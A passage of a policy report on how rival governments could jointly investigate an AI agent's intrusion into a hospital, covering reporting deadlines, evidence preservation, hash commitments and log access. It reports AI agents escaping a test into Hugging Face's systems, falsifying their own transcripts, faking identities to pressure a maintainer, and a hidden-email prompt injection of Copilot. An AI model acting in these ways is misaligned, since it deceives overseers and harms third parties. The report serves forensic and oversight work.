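| New York | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 24 hours | from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours, counted in much the same way | 24 hours | from 1 January 2028 |

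Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute gives that state's deadlines, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois starting date.

In December 2026, only California's rule applies, and its usual deadline is longer than the ten days Article IX allows for a reply. Washington might therefore have to answer B five days before the company had to report the incident to anyone in government.

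The 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", which is defined narrowly, so the danger to a hospital without its pharmacy system may not be enough to trigger it. In Illinois the term covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The stray accounting agent would count if it hurt a patient. The criminal's agent probably wouldn't, unless the damage was catastrophic, because it would be doing what its user wanted.

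Illinois also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the company might have nothing to report if an American intelligence service had lawfully run the agent. The reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though a smaller model may be capable of breaking into a hospital.

Even a prompt report would answer few of B's questions. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to attach the transcript or identify the customer. The report goes to the state, whose officials may pass it to Washington but don't have to. California officials have the same discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). California also doesn't release incident reports in response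 to public records requests, which would give the company some protection from publicity (CalMatters, 2025).

Before the United States could promise an answer in ten days, it would need a federal rule that let it require a named company to report on a named incident within two or three days. Morrison Foerster notes that all three states would let a developer meet some of their requirements by following equivalent federal ones, so a federal rule wouldn't necessarily make companies report everything twice. B's alert could also help, because New York's 72-hour reporting period will start once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Forwarding B's technical evidence to the company on the first night could start that period.

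If A is China, the starting point is its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh. Chinese officials presumably expect to hear about serious cases, but the plan doesn't give companies a reporting deadline that B could rely on. If the cloud provider or the customer were in the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers reporting incidents to regulators, could matter. A report to a European regulator wouldn't automatically reach A or B.

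Since the rules differ so much and are still changing, the protocol should have an annex in which each government lists the deadlines that bind its companies. Each would update its list whenever the law changed. B would then know from the first night how soon A could reasonably be expected to have an answer, and would be less likely to mistake a slow company for a government hiding something.

### When the accusation comes first

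A state can most easily answer a request for clarification before anyone has assigned blame. In October 2021, after blame had been assigned, the United Kingdom and 44 other states used Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny more than a year earlier. The United States supported the request while stating outright that Russian agents had poisoned him.

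The request was mild. Meier and Kelle (2021) point out that the states behind it treated the poisoning as a possible failure by Russia to enforce the ban on chemical weapons at home, which gave Moscow a way to save face. The states asked what Russia had done about the incident, what its investigations had concluded, what it would do next, and where its planned cooperation with the treaty's inspectors stood.

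Two days later Russia tabled a 235-page document and sent its own questions to several Western governments. Neither side learned much from the other's replies. Four of the governments answered on time, but Russia dismissed their answers as "bereft of substance" in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021). The United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions".

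The wording of the questions was part of the trouble, because a government asked for its conclusions can say it hasn't reached any. In a more precise question, Russia asked for the exact chemical composition of the substance in Navalny's samples. By Russia's account, Germany pointed it to an inspectors' report from which the formula had been removed at Germany's insistence. Sweden referred the question to Germany, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). There may have been good reasons to keep a nerve agent's formula secret, but the refusal let Russia present itself as the side looking for facts, although the United Kingdom noted that Russian doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken samples themselves.

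If A had sent the agent into the hospital, B should expect much the same treatment. A few rules would make stalling more awkward:

- Each question must ask for a specific record or measurement.
- A counter-request gets its own deadline and doesn't suspend the first one.
- A government that withholds a record must identify it and give a reason.

None of these would make a guilty government cooperate. In 2018, Russia had itself proposed using Article IX over the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England, so it evidently did not object to the procedure itself.

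The prospects are better if A is innocent, because it would gain from answering even after B had accused it. The protocol should provide that an answer admits nothing and that public accusations neither start nor stop the process. After saying on television that the outage was an attack, B's leaders might not want to accept A's explanation. A finding signed by their own experts would make it easier for them to back down, which is a good reason to let a case go on to a joint inquiry after an accusation.

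### Writing the terms of reference

An inquiry's written terms of reference list the questions it may answer and the powers it has. The governments should agree on standard questions before any incident, because afterwards each side will want questions that embarrass the other.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets investigators three tasks: to trace the system's actions, to explain them, and to find the component that contributed to the harm, even if it came from a supplier. Its example is an AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be tampered training data, a corrupted document store, an instruction hidden in something the assistant read, a model update, or a weak check on what the assistant was allowed to do. Investigators could identify any of these causes without naming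 a culprit.

For the hospital, six questions might look like this:

| Question | Kind |
|---|---|
| Which model and version ran the agent, and on whose machines? | Factual |
| What instructions did the agent receive, from its user or in text it read along the way? | Factual |
| Which of the agent's actions, in what order, disabled the pharmacy and admissions systems? | Factual |
| Which account started the run, and what registration and payment records exist for it? | Factual, but close to the line |
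| Was the person behind the account working for A's government? | Attribution |
| Should A's government or the company have prevented the intrusion? | Attribution |

The question about the agent's instructions would probably ease tensions most, since the answer could show that the agent had strayed from an ordinary job. It also has to cover text the agent read, because a third party could have planted an order in a document that an innocent logistics firm gave its agent.

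The account question would be the hardest to negotiate. A payment record might lead to a company that B's intelligence service recognises as a front. The drafters could require the joint team to report what the records contain but forbid it from investigating the people named in them. B could still investigate those people on its own, and A would have to decide whether to accept that.

Answering the question about prevention requires a standard of care that the two countries haven't agreed on. The team could instead ask which safeguards were switched on and whether any of them detected the intrusion, and B's officials could draw their own conclusions from the answer. Similarly, the team could list the account's other runs that month without saying whom its owner worked for.

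The terms should also match each question to the records needed to answer it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three parties investigating the financial firm's assistant: the firm, the model's developer, and an outside regulator. The regulator sees only the system's outward behaviour, so its conclusions are the least certain. A joint team that saw equally little of the hospital agent should be free to write "could not determine" and to list the records it asked for and didn't get.

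Neither government should be able to remove a standard question once an incident has happened, and adding one should require both to agree. The terms could also keep words such as "attack" and "negligent" out of the findings, since these are judgements about responsibility.

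## Preserving the evidence and proving it was not altered

A joint inquiry might begin weeks after the first alert, and by then many of the records it needs could be gone. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore start with the alert, before anyone has decided whether to hold an inquiry. This would be a fairly small burden on state A, because a company can preserve its files without showing them to anybody.

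### What disappears first

Forensic investigators usually start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply this rule to AI systems and sort the evidence into nine layers, from the shortest-lived to the most durable.

The most short-lived evidence is in the memory of the AI chips, which holds the model's intermediate calculations. The chips may overwrite these before they finish a single request, and with current tools investigators can hardly ever recover them afterwards. The context window, which is all the text available to the model at a given moment, is usually lost when the request ends unless the company's software logs it. Network traffic and tool commands survive only if someone recorded them at the time. The ordinary memory of the machines that run the agent lasts a little longer, but a restart wipes it.

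The next three layers are the logs of requests and answers, the document stores that the agent searches, and the saved traces of its actions along with any notes it keeps between tasks. All three are in storage but can still change. Logs are easy to copy if the company kept them. A document store is harder to preserve because people keep adding and removing files, so a copy made on Tuesday may lack the planted instruction that misled the agent the previous Friday. The model weights come next, and the training data comes last.

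This order puts the victim at a disadvantage, because the evidence B can reach decays fastest and the developer in A holds the most durable evidence. Unless the agent is still running when B's message arrives, the first three layers are almost certainly gone, and an instruction to preserve them cannot bring them back. The protocol would therefore have to require companies to log the context window and the tool commands continuously.

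Weights are durable, but after an update investigators may test the wrong version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links a behaviour to the exact version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No standard method exists yet, but a developer could approximate this by recording the version and settings in every log entry.

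### What to freeze in the first hour, day and week

For the hospital, the order of volatility suggests the deadlines below. B's organisations would count time from when they discover the intrusion, and A's from when A receives the alert.

| Deadline | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Both governments | Send preservation notices to the companies concerned |
| First hour | Developer and cloud provider | Pause any run that is still going, save its memory and context, and switch off automatic deletion |
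| First hour | Hospital | Copy the memory of affected machines before restarting them, if patients can wait |
| First day | Developer | Copy the transcripts, request logs, agent's notes and document stores, and forbid staff to delete the model version |
| First day | Cloud provider | Copy the compute records, connection logs and disks of the rented machines |
| First day | Hospital and its internet provider | Copy the network logs |
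| First week | Developer | Store a checked copy of the weights and related versions, with the change log and training records |
| First week | Customer whose account ran the agent | Save the files and tool settings that the agent used |
| First week | Both governments | Exchange lists of what their side has saved and what it has lost |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and anonymised session identifiers, as well as the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. To rerun an incident, investigators would also need the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in generating a model's answers.

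The people on duty will mostly be trying to stop the intruder, which can destroy evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes how staff had handled an earlier compromise on 5 July by taking the affected server offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials, which is a good order to follow. After a more serious alert two weeks later, they reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild a whole cluster, which overwrites evidence unless someone copies the disks first.

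OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family by 23 July, three days after it found signs that its agents were involved, but it discovered another version from the same family on 29 July. A week therefore seems a realistic deadline for locking down weights, though even a willing company may overlook a version.

The hospital's choice is harder because it needs its pharmacy working again. The protocol should let it restore the service first, as long as it records what it erased.

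### How a fingerprint exposes a changed file

To prove that nobody edited a file after it was frozen, a company can use a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 32-byte fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter gives an unrelated fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

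A hash commitment uses this property in four steps:

1. The developer adds a long, secret random number to the transcript and computes the fingerprint of the two together.
2. It signs the fingerprint and deposits it with someone outside its control, who records the time.
3. It keeps the transcript and the random number.
4. If the joint team later receives both, it computes the fingerprint again and compares the result with the deposit.

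A match shows that the transcript is the same one. A mismatch shows that something changed, though not who changed it or why.

The secret random number prevents B's experts from guessing the contents of a log entry. An entry such as "account 4417, login, 02:10" is so predictable that, without the number mixed in, they could fingerprint every likely account and minute until one matched the deposit.

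*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites, and North Korea feared that handing one over would give the United States a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea could commit to the complete list at the start and reveal the sites one by one as talks advanced. Similarly, A's company could commit to its whole log on the first day and leave its government to negotiate over who sees which parts.

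Philippe and colleagues also have the other side supply a random number to include in the calculation. If B put one in its alert, B would know that A's company had computed the fingerprint after the alert, and the time of the deposit would show that the company hadn't waited two weeks.

Rival states may not trust each other's hash functions. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) describe a system for tracking warheads that pairs an American hash function with a Russian one, so that a forger would have to defeat both. Their research centre showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The United States and China could pair SHA-256 with SM3, China's own standard. Pairing also gives some protection if one function is broken as it ages. Researchers eventually produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older function.

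### One fingerprint for a million records

If a company fingerprints a month of logs as a single file, it has to hand over the whole file to prove that one line was not altered. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company fingerprints each entry separately, joins neighbouring fingerprints in pairs, and fingerprints each pair. It keeps pairing and fingerprinting until one fingerprint, the root, is left, and deposits only that.

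A log might have four entries, the third being the command that shut down the pharmacy. To prove that this entry belongs to the log, the company hands over the entry and its random number, the fingerprint of entry four, and the joint fingerprint of entries one and two. The joint team fingerprints the third entry, combines that with the fourth's fingerprint, and combines the result with the joint fingerprint of the first two. It then checks that the final result matches the deposited root.

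With one million entries, the pairing takes 20 rounds, because 20 doublings of one give 1,048,576. The proof therefore needs one neighbouring fingerprint from each of 20 levels:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A's company could show B the shutdown command without revealing the other 999,999 entries or exposing any other customer's business. Doubling the length of the log would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

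*A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) presents a working prototype for parts of this. It seals records of messages between agents with cryptographic commitments and a signed receipt, and investigators can check them offline. That would suit two rivals, because A's and B's experts could each run the check on their own machines. The prototype doesn't cover how the evidence is stored or who may open it, which are the parts governments would argue about.

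### The record may have been false from the start

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the deposit, but not that it was true or complete when written. If A's intelligence service ran the agent through a front company, the log would name the front company and the fingerprint would still match. Agents can also tamper with their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found falsified passages in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated.

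Frequent deposits help with part of the problem. If a company's systems automatically deposit a root every hour, its staff can't rewrite Thursday's log after reading Friday's alert. Anyone who wanted to falsify the log would have to do it almost as it was being written, before knowing what B would ask.

Keeping the recording out of the agent's reach also helps. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate recorders at five points that an agent cannot avoid when acting: when it calls the model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. But there is no gap if a dishonest recorder never numbered the event, or if the agent acted through an unmonitored channel. Nobody has yet tested the design at full scale, and the recorders would slow agents down by an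 unknown amount.

### Comparing records that different people keep

A false record is much harder to maintain when others have their own records of the same event. If the hospital's network log, its internet provider's log and the cloud provider's log all show a connection to the hospital at ten past two, the developer will have to explain why its own log doesn't.

The Hugging Face investigation relied heavily on comparisons of this kind. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It recovered the agents' own logs from a third party's server they had used as a base and matched them against its platform logs. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced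 two of those credentials and had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the two companies could be fairly sure they were looking at one incident.

They were also willing to help each other, whereas rivals might each adjust their own records to fit, or to contradict, what they learned from the other. Both should therefore deposit fingerprints of their records before either shows the other anything. This includes B, since a hospital's log is no harder to forge than a developer's.

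The copies also have to be independent. A cloud provider based in A may answer to the same government as the developer, so a match between their logs is weaker evidence than a match with the logs of a provider in a third country. Records that a business needs for other purposes are probably more trustworthy. Perry and Zhukov argue that the American and Russian warhead databases are reliable because errors would be dangerous at home and foreign surveillance might expose a fake. A cloud provider's bills are another example, because the provider would also have to falsify its accounts to hide a job.

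Sardianos and colleagues turn this into a rule. One sealed record is enough to describe what the recorder logged, but naming a responsible party requires independent witnesses in separate organisations. A joint team wouldn't name culprits, but it could apply the same rule when identifying which account started the run, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Compute records are harder to cross-check because often only the cloud provider has them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest rerunning some of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which they admit is "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job, so that the record would no longer depend on the provider's honesty. If the receipts account for all of a data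 centre's capacity, no job can have been hidden. This works well against a secret training run, but a single agent uses so little computing power that rounding could hide it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with outside sensors, whose margin of error could hide a small deployment.

### Where to deposit the fingerprints

A's company could send the root to B's government and get a signed receipt, after which A couldn't change the root. B would learn nothing about the log from it. But other countries might not believe either side's account of the exchange, and B might refuse to sign receipts during a crisis.

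A neutral state such as Switzerland or Singapore could stamp the deposits instead. It would need only a small office, but both rivals might pressure it or try to break into its systems. An international body would have more standing with the rest of the world, but it would probably take longer to set up, and its members could quarrel over who runs it.

The third possibility is a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and that its operators can only add to. Sardianos and colleagues propose publishing roots in such a log, and similar logs already record the certificates that identify websites. Because many people hold copies, nobody can quietly backdate an entry. More elaborate versions spread control over many computers. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this removes the need to trust a single custodian, but that many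 such schemes for evidence have never been used outside the laboratory. A plain public log would be enough, but deposits would have to be routine, because a company that deposited only after incidents would reveal each one by doing so.

A company could send its roots to both the other government and a public log, since one root an hour comes to about 280 kilobytes a year, less than many photographs. It could start before there is any agreement. The UN disarmament research institute's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (UNIDIR, 2025) describes how a state without a treaty partner could make protected declarations about its missile silos under published rules.

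None of these places would hold the log itself. If A's company destroyed the transcript, the deposit would show only that some record had existed. A neutral state could keep an encrypted copy while the company kept the key. This would protect against accidents and hasty deletion, but A could still refuse to hand over the key.

### How long to keep the records

Ordinary retention periods are short. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. If the hospital's intruder ran under such a contract, there may be no transcript to preserve.

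Keeping logs for thirty days is enough if B traces the agent over the weekend and raises the alarm at once, but not if B needs six weeks. In the Navalny case, the questions to Russia came more than a year after the poisoning. The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short given how long intruders can go unnoticed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. This seems clearly to apply to an agent that can reach other organisations' networks, and six months would be a reasonable minimum for it. An alert should then suspend deletion until the inquiry ends.

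Longer storage increases the risk to privacy because transcripts contain what customers typed. The transcript in the hospital case might also contain records of B's patients that the agent had opened. B would then have its own reasons to limit who reads it.

Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints for years and the contents for a shorter time. The Merkle tree makes this easier because, if a person has a right to have an entry erased, the company can delete the entry and its random number but keep the fingerprint, and the rest of the log will still match the root. A cautious privacy regulator might object even to the fingerprint, so the drafters should ask beforehand. For records that must survive, *NovaFabric* (2026) offers a way to redact secrets and attach a signed statement of the redaction, so that an investigator can still verify what remains. Zero-retention contracts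 are harder to reconcile with a protocol. The simplest answer is a domestic law that requires a minimum log for agents with outside access, since legal duties already override those contracts.

### When a deposit is late or missing

When deposits are regular, everyone notices if one doesn't arrive. To make gaps harder to hide, Philippe and colleagues propose that each signed deposit include a fingerprint of the one before. If a company later removed an awkward hour of records, the fingerprint in the next deposit would no longer match.

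A gap in the deposits is a sign that something went wrong, but the cause may be innocent. In early July, OpenAI's agents created so much traffic on an internal software server that it became unavailable, and an agent could knock out a logging system in the same way. How much weight B should give a gap depends on how often the company misses deposits. If it misses one hourly deposit in a thousand, at random, the chance that at least one of the three deposits around the break-in is missing by accident is about 0.3%. If it misses one in ten, the chance is about 27%, and B can infer very little from the gap. An honest company therefore has good reason to make its deposits on time even in months without incidents.

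Investigators also need to know what the company was supposed to record. Sardianos and colleagues propose that the company publish a signed statement in advance, listing what it logs, what it doesn't, and how long it keeps each item. B could then tell a record that never existed from one that has gone missing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends responding to ambiguous signs in steps, first with a request for clarification and then with a focused investigation. If a deposit is late, the company could have a day to explain why and deposit what it has, marked as late. If the cloud provider's deposits for the same hours arrived on time, the joint team could examine those next.

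## What each side would hand over: logs, model access and compute records

Suppose A's company has preserved a transcript of the hospital run, a locked copy of the model and a month of compute records. B's experts will ask to see all of it. A's government will want to show as little as it can, because B is a rival in AI and the files needed to explain the break-in might also help B's companies build better models. The drafters therefore need to decide, for each kind of evidence, what investigators could learn from it about the incident, what else it would reveal to B, and how little of it the investigators would need to see.

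### Logs

Logs would answer most of the standard questions, but they are also full of other people's business. Ezell and colleagues list seven items that belong in an agent's activity log. For the hospital, they would work roughly like this:

| Item | What it could show | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Whether the developer told the agent to stay out of other people's systems | How the company designs its product |
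| User prompts | Whether somebody asked for a break-in or an invoice | The customer's business and personal data |
| Outside information the agent read | An order that a third party planted in a document | Other people's documents, including patient records |
| Logs of the scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model | Whether a filter or permission check failed | Weak points in the company's safeguards |
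| Reasoning traces | What the model wrote before it went looking for a password | Text that a rival could use to train its own models |
| Responses and actions | Which commands shut down the pharmacy system | Hacking methods and the hospital's weaknesses |
| Times, identifiers and locations | Whether the run matches the hospital's own logs | Who the customer is |

For each tool the agent used, Ezell and colleagues want the name and version, what the tool lets an agent do, the instructions that came with it, any personal data it stores and any errors it returned. They also want to know how the agent got access to the tool, which could matter a great deal here. The hospital's logs would show the same successful login whether the logistics firm gave its agent a hospital password for booking deliveries or the agent found the password in somebody's files.

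Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should report straight away from what it should keep for investigators. The first report would contain a redacted log, the exact version of the model, its settings and a description of the tools. The complete log, including the customer's prompts, would follow on request. This would suit two rival states, because one could send the other the first report without letting anyone into its buildings.

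Investigators will often need the second part as well. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The public notices described what had happened but left out the details needed to explain why. Ezell and colleagues point out that the assistant may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or may have identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email, the prompts and the model's reasoning to find out which.

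Even complete logs may not show what an agent was trying to do. In July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, as Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Although AISI ran the tests itself, it still could not be certain when it published its account at what point the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

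The joint team should therefore start with the actions and times from a single session, which are enough to establish what the agent did and in what order. It would need the prompts and the outside text to find out what the agent had been asked to do. It should ask for the reasoning traces last, and only if the rest doesn't explain why the agent left its task. Companies guard these traces closely. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, but allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts word for word.

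### What investigators can learn from the model

With black-box access, investigators can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, investigators can inspect everything, including the weights, and can retrain a copy to see how its behaviour changes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines these levels for outsiders who test a model before its release.

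Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" differently, to describe an investigator who has the logs, prompts and tool records but none of the model's internals. A protocol that promised only "grey-box access" could therefore cause a dispute over what the term covers. The drafters should list the items to be handed over instead of using such labels.

More access usually means more confidence in the findings. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case of the financial firm's assistant, the developer has white-box access and traces the bad advice to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has the logs and can show that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only black-box access and can't tell whether the fault is in the model or in what the model read.

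Each level of access also has risks for A. If the hospital's agent ran without the usual safety filters, investigators would need a version without them too, and a dishonest member of the team could use it to plan a real attack. Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's design, such as its size, from the probabilities that grey-box access reveals. White-box access without safeguards would let B's experts copy the weights, giving B the model permanently.

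For the hospital, the full transcript and a set of black-box reruns would probably be enough. White-box tests would become worthwhile if the transcript contained no order to break in and the reruns didn't reproduce the break-in, because someone might then have trained a backdoor (a hidden trigger for the behaviour) into the model. A's staff could run these tests while B's experts watched, so that B never held the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that even white-box techniques indicate a cause rather than prove it.

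### Why one rerun proves little

A rerun is only informative if it copies the original conditions. An update may have removed the behaviour, and a different system prompt may discourage it. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each word, so a rerun at a lower temperature may miss something the original agent did only occasionally. The tools and their access restrictions matter just as much, because a rerun can't show whether the agent would bypass a restriction it never encounters.

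The team would therefore need the right model and a replica of the hospital's network, which only B can supply. By providing the replica, B would show a rival's experts how its hospitals protect themselves and where they are unprotected.

Security measures can also limit what investigators can test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so Wijk and colleagues had extensive logs but could not query the model that had produced most of them. Deactivating and encrypting a dangerous model is sensible, but a protocol should require the company to keep the ability to restart it for supervised tests.

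Even under identical conditions, the same model can behave well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Suppose the hospital's agent would stray in one run out of ten. A single rerun would then look normal nine times out of ten. The chance that ten reruns would all look normal is still large:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 29 reruns. Charnock and colleagues note that companies' query limits can keep testers from getting statistically significant results, so the protocol should set a guaranteed number of reruns in advance.

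Reruns can make A's story of an accident more plausible, but they can hardly refute it. If 300 reruns produced no break-in, the true rate would probably be below 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs. But a popular model may do a million such jobs a day. If one job in 100,000 led to a break-in, there would be about ten break-ins a day, and 300 reruns would almost certainly produce none.

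Investigators could also use the model to check the transcript, by measuring how probable the model finds each recorded word given the text before it. In a genuine transcript, most words should be fairly likely. If someone in A had replaced an order to break in with a request to reconcile an invoice, the agent's next steps would look very unlikely after the new request. This check needs the exact version of the model and grey-box access, though A's staff could run it and hand over only the scores. A forger who had the model could generate more convincing text, so the team should still compare the transcript with the hospital's logs.

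### Compute records

Compute records are most useful for questions about large amounts of computing. Investigators can estimate the total with one formula, in which utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that they actually reach:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Take a data centre with 2,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that runs at 40% utilisation for ten days, or 864,000 seconds:

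2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 864,000 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is slightly under the 10²⁴ limit on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft superintelligence treaty. The same chips would reach the limit after about two weeks.

Such totals can help expose a hidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and outsiders verify some of the entries. The operator then shows that the remaining computing time is too little for anything forbidden. If the operator in this example could account for only 3 × 10²³ operations of customers' work, it would have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

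One agent's session is far too small to show up in this way. To produce a token, which is a word or part of a word, a model needs roughly two operations for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If the hospital's agent worked through ten million tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters, it used about

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The data centre gets through that many in two and a half seconds. An error of five percentage points in B's estimate of utilisation would be as large as 40,000 such sessions.

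The newest sensors don't help with this either. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work, which consisted of idling and inference (the ordinary running of a finished model). A detector then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an agent operating in a hospital's computers also runs on inference, so the detector would not be expected to flag it.

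Even for detecting training, the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm's threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that it had failed. Kimpson also summarises two other tests from 2026, which used detectors trained on examples of forbidden work. These were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, but their detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43% when the work was disguised in some unfamiliar ways.

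Investigators need job records to find out where the hospital's agent ran. If a criminal ran it on machines rented from a cloud provider, the provider's job record would identify those machines and the account that paid for them. If the agent ran on the developer's own service, the job record would be much less informative, because the same chips usually handle many customers' requests at once. Investigators would then need the developer's request log to identify the account behind the session.

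Network records link that session to the hospital. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Investigating one incident requires far less, so A could hand over only the records of connections to the hospital's addresses during the hours in question, plus those to any intermediate servers the agent used to reach them.

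Full compute records would reveal how much computing power a company has, when it is training its next model and who its customers are. For most of the hospital inquiry, the team would need only narrow answers, such as whether a certain account was running a job at ten past two and on which machines. The team would have a good reason to ask for more only if B suspected that other copies of the agent were still running.

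### Showing evidence without giving it away

Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem, because a factory may have legitimate secrets and still be under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* deals with this through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the inquiry. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. It can also let inspectors enter buildings they choose at random instead of opening all of them.

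In exchange, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods where possible and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Most of these rules would carry over to AI. A's company could hide other customers' entries and answer yes or no when asked whether a log contains the hospital's address. Random selection would work less well. Suppose the company hides 1,000 entries as irrelevant and lets the team open any 100 of them. If 30 of the hidden entries concern the hospital, the team has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10%, and a single entry may be all that matters in an incident like this. The team should therefore also be able to choose entries by time, starting with the minutes around the break-in.

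The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a reading room might work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and the company could remove non-public information from their report before publication. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that it sometimes misled them.

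B's experts would be unlikely to trust A's model to read A's transcripts, and A would not want B's model anywhere near them. The two sides could instead agree on an openly released model, which both can examine beforehand, and run it on a computer with no outside connection. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, has a comparable rule. The observed country may inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight or supply an aircraft of its own, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

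People will remember what they read even if their phones are taken away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. B could promise that nobody who read the transcripts would work on AI development for a year or two, though A would find that promise hard to check.

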